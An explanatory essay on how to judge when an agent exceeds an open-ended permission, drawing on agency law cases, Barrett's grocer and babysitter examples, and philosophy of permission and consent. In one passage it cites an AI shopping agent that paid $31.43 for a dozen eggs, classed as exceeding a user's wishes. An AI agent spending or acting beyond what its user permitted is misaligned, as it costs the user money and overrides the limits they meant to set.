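# Judging When an Agent Exceeds an Open-Ended Permission

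## What an open-ended permission is, and three questions about its use

An open-ended permission is a permission to act or spend on someone else's behalf that names a task or an aim but states no limit on amount or means. Everyday examples include "use my card", "buy apples for the store" and "do what is needed". The person or body that gives the permission is the grantor, and whoever acts under it is the agent. Parents give such permissions to babysitters, shopkeepers to clerks, clients to lawyers and legislatures to government departments. The subject arises in moral philosophy, in questions about what a person has consented to, and in the law of agency, the body of rules about people who act for others, where the grantor is called the "principal". Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the standard summary of those rules in the United States,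 an agency relationship requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent to agree to do so.

Grantors leave limits out partly because they have no choice. A business-law text from Lumen Learning points out that nobody can set down an agent's duties step by step, and that even an agent with a single task has some freedom in how to do it. Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school texts, gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to authorize the half-inch socket or the direction in which to turn it, but the request hardly allows the repairer to open a research laboratory and develop new braking technology. Discretion is the agent's freedom to choose among the acts the permission allows, such as using one socket or another. Those acts make up the scope of the permission,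 and opening the laboratory is not one of them.

Most disputes concern acts less absurd than the laboratory. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants to let a government agency make decisions of vast economic and political significance. She gave two examples from ordinary life.

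In one of Barrett's examples, a grocer tells a clerk to "go to the orchard and buy apples for the store." The grocer usually keeps 200 apples on hand, and the clerk buys 1,000. Barrett concludes that the clerk had no authority to do this, because the grocer would have spoken more directly if she had wanted such an unusual purchase. The 200 apples are the baseline, meaning the amount or kind of act that the grantor would ordinarily expect. A clerk could exceed the baseline without doing anything wrong, for example by buying 220 apples because the orchard sold them by the crate. The intended limit is the most that the grocer would accept under the instruction as she gave it. It is somewhere above 200, but she did not state it and very likely never had a number in mind. If Barrett is right, the limit is below 1,000, but her example doesn't settle whether buying 350 would exceed it.

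In the other example, a parent hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The sitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett allows that the trip may literally fit the instruction but finds it "highly doubtful" that the trip fits a reasonable understanding of it. However, only 8% of respondents thought the trip violated the instruction in a survey of roughly 500 people that the law professor Josh Blackman describes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*. The baseline here is a kind of outing, such as a visit to the local ice cream parlor or movie theater, rather than a number. The trip costs more, goes further, and keeps the children away from home overnight without the parent's knowledge. The example would be harder if the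 sitter departed from the baseline in only one of these ways, such as with an expensive afternoon close to home.

Barrett then lists facts that could change her verdict. If the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, the sitter would have had something close to specific permission for the trip. If the parent had mentioned budgeting $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment, the sitter could have taken her to expect higher spending, though not any particular outing. If she had shown the sitter where the suitcases were in case the children spent a night elsewhere, that would have covered the overnight stay but not the cost. Other facts require no communication from the parent. If this sitter had taken the children on such trips before, the baseline would be different. If the sitter were a grandparent, the same words would plausibly give more latitude. The trip would also look different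 if one parent had left the children with the other, since the two share authority over them. Barrett explains this last point by saying that the parent is in charge of the babysitter, so people expect the parent to make any significant decision herself.

The sitter knew or could see every fact on that list. A parent who had set aside $2,000 without telling anyone might not mind the trip, but the sitter would still have had no reason to think so.

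### Scope, discretion and payment

"Was she allowed to do that?" can mean three different things. People often confuse them, but answering one does not settle the others. The first question is whether the act was within the scope of the permission. The second is whether the agent used her discretion reasonably. The third is who should bear the consequences if she did not, or if she acted outside the scope.

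An action can be within the scope of a permission and still be a poor use of discretion. If the parent did leave tickets on the counter and the sitter set off for the park in a snowstorm, the trip was within scope, but going that day was a bad decision. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), which compares human agents with software ones, describes an agent who uses discretion better. A principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day and allows up to $100. The agent finds one carrier at $75 and another at $95, and chooses the more expensive one because the other has been unreliable recently. The principal might have preferred to save the $20, but the choice was the agent's to make. If the agent had spent $150, the purchase would have exceeded the limit no matter how good the reasoning was.

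When a permission has no stated limit, it can be hard to tell whether an agent used bad judgment or lacked authority. Riedl and Desai mention an AI shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, and they class it with agents that exceed a user's wishes. The quantity was ordinary, so only the price is in question. If a request for groceries carries an unspoken condition that the agent pay a sensible price, the purchase was outside the scope of the permission. It was within scope but foolish if the request carries only an expectation that the agent will shop with care. Riedl and Desai add that the right choice would not be obvious during a bird flu outbreak, since the agent would have to weigh a high price against leaving the user without a staple food.

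### When the grantor pays for what the grantor did not permit

A credit-card case from Alabama shows that who must pay is a separate question from what the permission covered. In April 1975 Robert Martin gave his American Express card to a business associate, E. L. McBride, for use in a joint venture. Martin said he told McBride to charge no more than $500, and he had written to American Express beforehand to ask that the total on his account not exceed $1,000. The statement he received in June showed about $5,300. McBride returned the card and disappeared shortly afterwards. Martin refused to pay, and American Express sued him.

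Martin lost. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 for "unauthorized use", which it defines as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Writing for the state's Court of Civil Appeals in *Martin v. American Express, Inc*, Judge Bradley (1978) held that a cardholder who voluntarily lets another person use the card has authorized the use and is responsible for all the resulting charges. Martin argued from agency law that a principal may presume that his agent will keep within his authority, but Bradley declined to apply common-law principles to a statute whose words he found clear. Martin's letter did not help him, because Bradley knew of no statute, contract or trade custom that obliged a card company to enforce a cap chosen by the customer. Bradley thought Martin "merely to be the victim of his own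 generosity", but worried that a dishonest cardholder could let friends run up hundreds of dollars in charges and then pay only $50.

Martin's permission was not open-ended, since by his account he had set a limit of $500. That makes the separation easier to see. On that account, McBride exceeded the limit more than tenfold, which is clear without any theory of unstated limits. Bradley could believe Martin and still rule against him. He wrote that McBride's authority, "if not actual, remained apparent" even after the charges passed $500.

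Actual authority is, roughly, the power to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes. Apparent authority, as the American Law Institute defines it, exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates this with a gas station. Richard, the owner, lets Paul sell gas but not car-care products, because Paul haggles with the customers. On his way out, Richard tells a customer, Jess, that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul then agrees to sell Jess two air fresheners in Richard's name, Richard probably has to honor the sale, because Jess had no way of knowing that Paul was breaking his instructions. If Paul agrees to sell her the station and the land under it, Richard probably does not have to honor that, because a reasonable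 customer would not think that a shop attendant could sell the premises. Richard's open-ended statement is therefore limited by what Jess could reasonably take it to mean. In the last variation, Jake, who does not work there, walks in wearing a uniform he bought online and sells someone air fresheners. The customer's belief is reasonable, but Richard owes nothing because he did nothing to cause it.

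On this test, the merchants who took Martin's card had a fair claim to rely on it. American Express's position is less clear, because if it had received a letter asking it to hold the account to $1,000, it might not have had reason to believe that the card's user was authorized to charge five times as much. Bradley considered the letter only in deciding what duties the company had, so his ruling is better evidence of how card law divides losses than of the scope of Martin's permission.

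Card law still follows his rule. A Louisiana court found the decision persuasive in *Cities Service Co. v. Pailet* (1984). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, now publishes the same rule in its official commentary to *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. If a cardholder gives a card to a family member or coworker who then exceeds the authority given, the cardholder owes the money, unless the cardholder has told the creditor that this person may no longer use the card. The parent in Barrett's example would owe the card company for the hotel and the rollercoasters, regardless of whether "make sure the kids have fun" covered them. A parallel rule applies to debit cards. BankersOnline's *Bank Obligation/Liability Charges Under Reg E* discusses a customer whose daughter used a card for her own legal expenses and then for her boyfriend's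 release from jail. The customer bears that loss too.

### What the agent owes, and what later approval changes

A grantor who has paid the outsider may still have a claim against the agent. The American Law Institute states that an agent has a duty to act only within the scope of actual authority. Even an agent who oversteps unwittingly breaches this duty, and DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, remarks in *Ratification* that many agents who overstep are "simply mistaken". In Riedl and Desai's mail example, the agent who spent $150 against a limit of $100 would have to pay the $50 difference. By the same arithmetic, McBride owed Martin about $4,800, but the claim was probably worth nothing because McBride had disappeared.

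The subtraction works only because both limits were stated. The grocer cannot bill the clerk for 800 apples, because 200 was never the limit and nobody knows how many the grocer would have accepted. Under an open-ended permission, we can sometimes know that an agent went too far without knowing by how much.

Sometimes the outsider has no claim against the grantor, as with the customer who bought air fresheners from Jake. That customer can instead seek damages from the person who made the sale. Ham explains in a law blog post, *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, that someone who acts for another implicitly promises to have the authority to do so. If that promise is false, even through an innocent mistake, they owe damages to a person who reasonably relied on it.

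None of this helps much when the agent is software. Human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, as Riedl and Desai observe, but software agents cannot. Kiplinger, a personal-finance publisher, reports that banks hold the user responsible when an AI shopping agent buys the wrong thing, but its only source for this is one company's chief executive.

A grantor can also approve an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same legal effect as if the agent had actual authority when acting. Suppose the grocer inspects the 1,000 apples, learns what they cost, and puts them on sale at a discount. DeMott notes that courts may infer consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit of an agent's act, so the grocer would probably have ratified the purchase and would owe the orchard the price. Her ratification would not show that the clerk was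 entitled to buy the apples, because a purchase within the scope of the permission would not have needed ratifying.

Approval after the event must meet a stricter standard than permission beforehand. According to DeMott, a principal may consent in advance, in general terms, to everything the agent will do on her behalf, but open-ended consent has no effect afterwards, when she must know all the material facts and make clear which conduct she is accepting. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, which federal courts in the western United States use, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. So a grocer who says "whatever you did is fine" before seeing the delivery has not ratified anything.

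It is less settled whether ratification also releases the agent from liability to the principal. If ratification were all-or-nothing, the principal would lose every claim against the agent. DeMott thinks this can be unfair, because a principal may ratify only to avoid a larger loss. For example, a grocer who pays the orchard to keep it as a supplier has not necessarily forgiven the clerk. Legal systems limit this effect to varying degrees.

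### Overreach and self-dealing

Overreach is acting outside the scope of a permission while still pursuing the grantor's aim. The clerk and the babysitter both did this. The clerk was stocking the store, and the children presumably had fun. Overreach can even serve the aim better than a permitted act would. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Barrett's Textualist Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine*, the law professor Ilya Somin imagines a contractor who is given authority to "modernize and improve" an old deck, then tears it down and builds a bigger one. Somin grants that this might modernize the deck more than any repair, but he still thinks most readers of the agreement would say the contractor had exceeded his authority.

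Self-dealing is a different wrong, as an example from Riedl and Desai shows. An agent told to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent bought the right goods in the right quantity and charged no more than the principal had agreed to spend, but it broke the duty of loyalty. The American Law Institute states this as a duty to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. The duty also forbids the agent from using the principal's property for its own purposes.

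The two can occur together. DeMott recounts *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. Taking the money would have been theft even if the client had been content with the settlement.

Context can also widen an open-ended permission to cover a large act, as the tickets on the counter do for the amusement park, but it does not so easily widen the permission to cover private gain. For consent to self-dealing to count, the American Law Institute requires that the agent act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly, and that the principal consent to a specific transaction or to a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course. "Do what is needed" specifies neither. The amount also matters differently, because an agent who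 pockets $20 has been disloyal even though $20 would not be an extravagant purchase. Bradley does not record what the $5,300 bought in Martin's case, so McBride may have overspent on the joint venture or spent the money on himself, but American Express could collect from Martin either way.

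## The view that the words of the permission set its limit

On the simplest account, an open-ended permission covers whatever its words cover. If the grocer in Barrett's example says "buy apples for the store" without giving a number, the clerk may buy 1,000 apples, and a grocer who wanted fewer should have said so. Few people would accept this result in every case, and Barrett rejects it in this one, but there are good reasons to hold grantors to their words.

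The grantor chose the words. The grocer knew how many apples she usually sells, how much money was in the account and how much waste she could afford, and the clerk may have known very little of this. Adding "no more than 300" would have taken her two seconds. When one person can prevent a misunderstanding that easily, it seems fair for her to bear the consequences if she doesn't. This argument works better for amounts than for means, because a single number caps the spending on any task, but a parent who tries to list every outing a babysitter should avoid will leave something out.

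The agent also needs notice of the limit before she acts. At the orchard she can recall what the grocer told her, but not a figure that the grocer kept to herself or never thought of. Since the agent is liable even if she exceeds the limit unknowingly, a limit she could not have discovered would make her liable for an honest mistake.

People who work out a permission's limits afterward also tend to be swayed by the outcome, a bias that psychologists have measured. If the 1,000 apples rot, the grocer may well remember her instruction as an order for the usual quantity. If a frost ruins the rest of the county's crop the next day, she may congratulate the clerk on her initiative. The clerk did the same thing on the same instruction in both cases, so her authority must have been the same too. The wording of the instruction, unlike the grocer's memory of what she wanted, does not change with the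 outcome.

### A short cargo of sugar

The classic legal authority for making grantors bear the risk of their own wording is *Ireland v Livingston*. In 1864 Joseph Livingston, a merchant in Liverpool, wrote to George Ireland's firm of commission agents in Mauritius that they could ship him 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price, including freight and insurance, and added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them get a suitable vessel. The agents could buy only about 400 tons at that price. They shipped what they had, and Livingston refused to accept it.

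Livingston took his letter to mean a single cargo of between 450 and 550 tons, which the agents had not sent. The agents took it to mean that they should buy up to about 500 tons and send what they could get. The Court of Queen's Bench found for the agents, the Exchequer Chamber reversed that decision, and in April 1872 the House of Lords ruled for the agents. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order can bear two meanings and the agent honestly adopts one of them, the principal cannot disown the result by saying he meant the other, because his own failure to write clearly caused any departure from his intention.

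ICLR, which publishes the standard law reports for England and Wales, indexes the case under both "Principal and Agent" and "Vendor and Purchaser". The distinction matters because a seller who promises 500 tons and delivers 400 has broken a contract, while an agent who buys for someone else under a price limit can buy only what the market offers.

Courts elsewhere adopted the rule. LawNet's *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (2016), an online copy of a much older judgment from Ceylon, discusses instructions with two possible interpretations in similar terms, and refers to an agent who chooses between them "fairly and honestly". In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the disputed document could reasonably be read as letting agents make provisional contracts, which would bind their principals unless the principals gave notice that they would not perform. The court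 applied *Ireland v Livingston* and held that if the other side had relied on that reading and the principals had not objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the principals agreed. Their silence therefore counted against them, as well as the wording of the document.

These cases help the apple clerk less than one might expect. The agents in Mauritius bought less than Livingston had ordered, so his bill was smaller than the one he had been ready to pay. His letter was also ambiguous, whereas the grocer's instruction just doesn't give a quantity. "Buy apples" doesn't have one meaning on which the number is 200 and another on which it is 1,000. Lord Chelmsford's rule protects an agent who acts on a fair reading of the order, and a court can't tell from the grocer's words alone whether 1,000 apples is a fair reading. The agents also could not easily have asked what Livingston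 meant, because a letter between Mauritius and Liverpool took weeks, while an agent with a telephone has less of an excuse for guessing.

### A search for a forbidden purpose

The argument from notice is strongest in criminal law, where someone who misjudges a limit may go to prison. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a state license plate database, which his department allowed officers to use only for law enforcement. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate and find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

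The US Supreme Court (2021) reversed the conviction in *Van Buren v. United States* by six votes to three. Under the statute, a person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain information that he is "not entitled so to obtain", and the two sides disagreed about the word "so". The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's interpretation would have brought in limits on the circumstances of access, including limits on purpose, from almost any source, such as a private agreement or a website's terms of service. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to the method mentioned earlier in the sentence, using a computer that he had authority to access. Barrett, writing for the majority, found his interpretation more plausible. On her account, the test is whether a person has access to a particular part of the computer system, and Van Buren had access whatever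 his reasons for using it.

Barrett relied mainly on the statute's wording, but she thought the consequences of the government's interpretation also counted against it. Many employers tell their staff to use work computers only for business. If breaking such a rule were enough to violate the statute, an employee who read the news on her work computer could be a federal criminal. Liability would also depend on how an employer happened to phrase its policy. A rule against *accessing* a file for private reasons could make someone a criminal, while a rule against *using* the file for private reasons afterward might not.

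Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, reasoned from ordinary ideas about property. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. In Thomas's view, Van Buren's right to the information was similarly limited to the purpose for which he had it.

Barrett wrote for the majority that Van Buren had plainly flouted his department's policy. She held only that breaking the policy in this way was not the crime that Congress had defined, not that he had permission to run the search. Anyone who thinks that the words of a permission set its limit should agree that he exceeded his, because the department had stated which purposes a search could serve. The case is also one of self-dealing rather than overreach, since Van Buren ran the search for money.

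Barrett's worry about turning employees into criminals doesn't carry over to ordinary disputes between grantors and agents. The department could still discipline or dismiss Van Buren. Acquitting a defendant need not impose a loss on anyone else, but excusing the clerk leaves the grocer with 800 unwanted apples. The demand that people be able to discover a limit before they cross it does carry over, though the limit need not be a technical barrier such as a password. An essay in the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that if courts give legal force to passwords, they should give the same force to cease-and-desist letters. The Supreme Court left open whether written policies could bar access in the way software does.

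### Why permitting an act does not permit every way of doing it

Everyone could agree to go by the words of a permission and still not know which acts it covers. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A problem about permission* (1979), showed how hard it is to work this out from the words. He imagines a game in which a master controls a slave by commands and permissions. At any moment only some possible courses of events are acceptable, and Lewis calls the set of these the sphere of permissibility.

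Let P be the sphere as it stands and A the set of all courses of events in which the slave does what the master has just mentioned. A command shrinks the sphere to P ∩ A, the part of P in which the slave obeys. Lewis thinks it is far from realistic to say that a permission expands the sphere to P ∪ A, which would add every course of events in which the slave does the permitted thing. In his example, the slave has orders to carry rocks every day and to leave the master's wine alone. On Thursday the master tells him that he need not work on Friday. The slave still may not stay away on Saturday too, or spend Friday drinking in the wine cellar, although in both cases he would not be working on Friday. So the new sphere consists of P and only some of A, and as Lewis puts it, "The Master has not said which ones."

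The same problem arises for the clerk. Suppose the grocer has always bought the fruit herself, and the clerk has a standing order not to buy apples. One morning the grocer tells the clerk, "You may buy apples for the store." Buying 40 apples is one way of doing this, and so is buying 1,000. Lewis considers five rules that might pick out the permitted ways, and most of his replies apply to the clerk with little change.

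A permission might add as little as possible to what was already acceptable. Taken strictly, the smallest addition is a single course of events, in which the clerk picks out particular apples at a particular minute. Any realistic permission leaves more choice than that. In *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, which takes up Lewis's puzzle, the MIT philosopher Stephen Yablo also points out that this single course of events need not be a sensible one. The clerk might be permitted only to buy 1,000 apples.

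Perhaps the permission instead makes acceptable whatever most resembles what was acceptable before. Until now the clerk could buy no apples, and the nearest thing to buying none is buying one, so the permission would cover only one apple. In Lewis's example, the slave would have to spend his day off lifting weights, because that most resembles carrying rocks. A better standard of resemblance might avoid this, but finding the right standard is the original problem.

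A more promising idea is that some forbidden acts are worse than others and that a permission covers only the least bad. Buying 1,000 apples against orders would have been a worse breach than buying 40, so it seems right that the larger purchase stays forbidden. Lewis concedes that this may be correct, but objects that nobody has explained how the ranking changes as the master issues new commands and permissions. Lewis later adds that the ranking must shift to make the master's words true, but that this requirement does not determine how it shifts. Yablo makes the more basic objection that the rule permits too little. If someone bans eating animals and then permits lobster, the rule would allow only a nibble, because nibbling was a lesser offense than eating the whole lobster. By the same reasoning, the clerk could buy only one apple. Yablo concludes that when a permission cancels a ban,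 the ban should have no further influence on what the agent may do.

The fourth rule limits the permission to what serves the purposes behind the instructions. The store needs fruit to sell and has no use for a cellar full of rotting apples, so the permission covers only purchases that serve the store. Lewis answers that if the clerk knows what would serve the store, she can act on that knowledge and ignore her instructions, and if she doesn't know, she can't work out what the permission covers. He allows that an agent might know just enough to interpret an instruction but not enough to do without it, but he finds it hard to believe that the practice depends on agents knowing exactly that much.

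This is his least convincing reply, because most employees seem to be in that middle position. The clerk knows roughly how fast the store sells apples, but she doesn't know whether the grocer wants any from this orchard this week. She learns that from the instruction and works out the rest from her own knowledge of the store. Yablo's objection is harder to answer if the purpose in question is that of the old ban. If the grocer banned apple-buying to save money, the smallest purchase again serves that purpose best.

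The last rule treats the agent's standing orders as a list. When the grocer gives a permission, the clerk strikes out the orders that conflict with it and keeps the others. If the list contains "buy no apples", the clerk strikes it out and may now buy 1,000. But the grocer could have expressed the same ban as two orders that work together, "do not buy between 1 and 300 apples" and "do not buy more than 300 apples". The clerk could obey either one and still buy apples, so she has to decide which to strike. If she strikes the first, she may buy up to 300, which is a sensible result, but if she strikes the second, she may buy apples only if she buys more than 300.

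Lewis gets similar results by rewriting the slave's orders. With separate orders for each day, striking out Friday's gives the right answer. If the orders instead require work "every morning of the week" and "every afternoon of the week", both conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees the slave on Saturday as well. The outcome depends on how someone divides a list that the master and slave may never have written down. The clerk's case is worse because she needs a division at a number, and an open-ended permission doesn't specify one.

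Yablo proposes a rule that he considers better. An act stays forbidden if there was some other reason against it, one that could have applied even if the agent had obeyed the ban that the grantor has now lifted. A slave who stays home on Saturday breaks an order that he could also have broken after working on Friday, so Saturday is still a working day. The rule handles the holiday well, and it would also forbid the clerk to pay for apples with money that the grocer had told her to keep for wages. But it would not forbid her to buy 1,000 apples with other money if the only order against doing so was the order to buy no apples, because she cannot break that order without buying apples. Yablo's rule forbids the large purchase only if there is a separate standing order against extravagance, and a grocer who doesn't state a number probably hasn't stated that order either.

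Lewis doubts that a complete solution exists. He borrows a case from Thomas Cornides in which a child is commanded to play only if they do their homework, and to watch television only if they play. A parent then permits the child to watch television and not do the homework. Lewis thinks it could remain unclear, even to someone who knew everything relevant about the family, whether the child may watch television without doing the homework or playing. If so, no principle can settle every case and also be clearly correct.

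Logicians who try to formalize permission face the same difficulty. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) distinguishes weak permission, which is roughly the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which includes a free choice among alternatives. If the grocer gives the clerk only weak permission to buy apples, she learns that some purchase is acceptable but not which one. If strong permission extends to every way of buying them, she may buy 1,000. Unrestricted free choice also causes a problem that *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls "permission explosion". In its example, someone is obliged to pay a bill but has permission to work or relax or not pay it, and free choice then gives him permission not to pay it.

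The same paper describes a narrower idea, more useful here, that a permission also covers any act whose prohibition would stop someone from using the permission. The clerk may therefore travel to the orchard and hand over the grocer's money, though nobody mentioned either. This explains why some unstated means are allowed, but it does not settle how many apples she may buy. Forbidding a purchase of 1,000 apples would not prevent the clerk from buying 200, so she cannot claim that the larger purchase is necessary for the smaller one.

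### Reading the words in context

Defenders of this view can reply that they always meant words to be read in context. "Buy apples for the store" means one thing to a clerk in a small grocery and another to a buyer for a supermarket chain, because "for the store" connects the purchase to what the store can sell. Lewis's puzzle shows that no simple formula determines which acts the words of a permission cover, but people understand many words without a formula. We use the word "tall" successfully, though nobody can state the exact height at which a person becomes tall. Lewis himself says that the slave's limits are "understood". On this version of the view, the clerk exceeded her permission because in that store the grocer's sentence did not mean 1,000 apples. A defender can say something similar about the babysitter's trip, even if ordinary people's judgments of rule-breaking often follow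 the literal meaning.

This reply requires the clerk to take into account the grocer's usual stock of 200, which her instruction doesn't mention, so she can no longer find her limit just by remembering what the grocer said. She has fair notice only if she also knows the context. People who look to the evident purpose of a permission accept the same condition, because they ask what a reasonable agent would gather from what she knew at the time. The arguments from notice and hindsight are therefore good arguments against a limit that exists only in the grantor's mind, but they don't favor the words over the evident purpose.

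The two views still differ when the words and the purpose are both clear but permit different things. Suppose the grocer writes "buy up to 1,000 apples", and the clerk then sees the store's refrigeration break down. If the words set the limit, she still has authority to buy 1,000, though doing so would be a poor use of her discretion. The purchase may be outside her authority altogether if the purpose sets the limit. Or suppose the orchard has run out of apples and is selling pears cheaply. The word "apples" doesn't cover pears in any context, but the purpose of stocking the store might.

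The views can also differ when an order has two fair readings. Lord Chelmsford would let an honest agent rely on either one. Someone who looks to purpose will ask which reading fits the purpose better, and may hold the agent responsible for choosing the other. But the views will usually agree about "buy apples" with no number given, because someone who goes by the words and reads them in context has to ask what the apples were for.

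## The view that the grantor's intention sets the limit

If asked why the clerk may not buy 1,000 apples, Barrett's grocer would probably answer that she never meant that many. Her answer suggests a simple view: a permission covers exactly what the grantor meant it to cover. On this view, her words are evidence of what she meant, but they don't set the limit.

Philosophers have worked out this view most fully for consent. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveler who borrows a car to catch a flight. By consenting, the owner releases the traveler from a duty not to take the car. The grocer's instruction similarly releases the clerk from the ordinary duty not to spend the grocer's money, though only for some purchases. Unlike the loan, the instruction also gives the clerk a job to do, but in both cases we can ask which acts the release covers.

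### The Permissive Intention Principle

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, examines several principles that might determine the scope of a person's consent. One is the Permissive Intention Principle, which Dougherty used to accept and now rejects. As Woodard states it in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, an act is within the scope of a person's consent if and only if she intends to release the other person from the duty not to do it, provided that she has no conflicting intention.

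Intending to release someone from a duty is different from wanting them to act. A host who tells his guests to help themselves to the wine may hope they leave the best bottle alone, but if he meant to free them to open it, they may. So under this principle, whether the clerk may buy 1,000 apples depends on whether the grocer meant to leave the clerk free to buy them, not on whether she wanted them.

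In the chapter summary for *The Permissive Intention Principle*, Dougherty describes a permissive intention as dividing possible interactions into those the person intends to permit and those she doesn't. This offers an answer to Lewis's puzzle about the slave's day off, because the master may have meant to permit only some ways of spending Friday, even though he didn't say so.

The argument for the principle starts from the value of autonomy. People have rights over their homes, bodies and money, and consent lets them decide when others may cross those boundaries. If consent is valuable because it gives people this control, it seems a person should be able to waive a right just by deciding to, since having to communicate the decision is an extra burden. Woodard explains that the argument then extends to what a person consents to, because deciding whether to consent is worth little if she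 can't also decide what she is consenting to. A grocer would have little control over her money if she could decide only whether to send a clerk to the orchard, while somebody else decided how much the clerk spent there.

This shows that the grantor's choices should affect the scope of her permission, but not that they have to do so through private intentions. The grocer can already control the amount by saying "no more than 300". Counting her private intentions would give her more control only over limits she doesn't state, and that is worth little for an amount, which she can state so easily.

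### Consent as a state of mind

If intentions set the limits of consent, that suggests consent is itself a state of mind. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend this position in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* against an earlier article by Dougherty, which compared consent to promising. They agree that a promise must reach the person it is made to. But they think consent is only an attitude, so it can change what another person may do even if nobody communicates it.

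The three authors describe the attitude slightly differently. According to Dougherty's *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (2019), Hurd takes it to be an intention that the act take place, Westen includes acquiescence, and Alexander describes an intention to forgo any complaint. They developed these accounts mainly for sexual consent, but the differences would also affect the clerk. Suppose the grocer hopes for 200 apples and privately resolves to put up with 350. Alexander's account seems to cover a purchase of 350, because she has given up her complaint against it, but Hurd's seems not to, because she doesn't intend it to happen.

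Alexander, Hurd and Westen support their position with a case about a party. Jane wants Jim to come and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he isn't welcome, but Jim comes anyway. They think Jim has Jane's consent to be there, although he doesn't know it. Dougherty replies that Jane expressed her decision publicly when she spoke to Ken, so the case doesn't show that a wholly private decision is enough for consent.

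People disagree about whether a wholly private decision can count as consent. In one of Dougherty's examples, a car owner is willing to let others use his property but has never said so. A joyrider breaks into the car, drives it around and returns it. Dougherty thinks the joyrider acted without consent, and Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, agrees. Renzo describes a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't speak to him but silently decides to let him have it, so that he won't become a thief. Renzo thinks this decision is enough to prevent a theft, though the son still behaves disrespectfully. He calls this kind of consent defective because it can leave the son with a duty to apologize or explain himself.

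Alexander, Hurd and Westen also object that if consent had to be communicated, the criminal law would have to treat a person who goes ahead with someone secretly willing as harshly as one who goes ahead with someone unwilling. Dougherty answers that both may act wrongly while one acts much worse. The same answer applies to the clerk. If she buys 1,000 apples with no reason to think the grocer wants that many, she has taken a liberty with the grocer's money even if the grocer secretly wants them, but she has done less harm than if the grocer had wanted 200.

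### The wrong dog

Grantors are often mistaken about what they are permitting. Woodard imagines inviting a friend to her summer home and saying, "Please, bring your dog!" She pictures a golden retriever, but the friend owns a labrador. It seems obvious that the friend may bring the labrador. Woodard uses the example to illustrate what Dougherty calls the Mistake Objection, which is that an act can be within the scope of consent even if the person who consented didn't intend to permit it.

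As it stands, the example isn't a serious problem for the view. The host presumably meant to permit the friend's dog and merely had a false belief about its breed. Liberto argues in *Intention and sexual consent* (2017) that we can consent to something without intending all of its features, as when we consent to a gamble. Someone who agrees to a gamble accepts a range of outcomes without picking one, and the host could accept a range of dogs in the same way.

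Woodard's other version is harder to answer. The host still says "bring your dog", but privately intends that the friend not bring a labrador. Woodard finds it intuitive that the friend may bring one anyway. Bromwich (2023) gives a similar case in *The Scope of Consent*, a review of Dougherty's book. Someone says that a friend may borrow her car, but only because she falsely believes it won't start. She never meant to lend it, so on the Permissive Intention Principle, a friend who drives it away lacks her consent.

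The same thing can happen with amounts. Suppose the grocer tells a new clerk, who has no idea how many apples the store sells, to buy ten crates. The grocer has in mind crates that hold 20 apples, but the orchard packs 100 to a crate. Unlike the host who pictured the wrong breed, the grocer cares about the feature she got wrong. She meant the clerk to buy both ten crates and 200 apples, which is impossible with the orchard's crates.

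Woodard suggests a reply that Dougherty doesn't explicitly consider. A defender of the view could accept that the friend had no consent to bring the labrador, but say she is blameless because she acted on what looked like consent. This explains why we wouldn't criticize her. The reply is less satisfying in the clerk's case, because agency law makes agents liable even when they overstep by honest mistake. If the scope of the permission was 200 apples, the clerk may owe the grocer money for following her instruction exactly. The defender could propose a different rule about who pays, but then the grocer's private intention would settle very little between them.

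The grantor's ignorance causes a more general problem for the view. The philosopher Neil Manson, in a reference entry also called *The Scope of Consent*, describes a patient who lets a clinician take her blood without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. She can't have intended to permit taking blood with a Scottish syringe. Every act has countless features that nobody has thought about, and if the grantor had to intend all of them, she could never permit anything.

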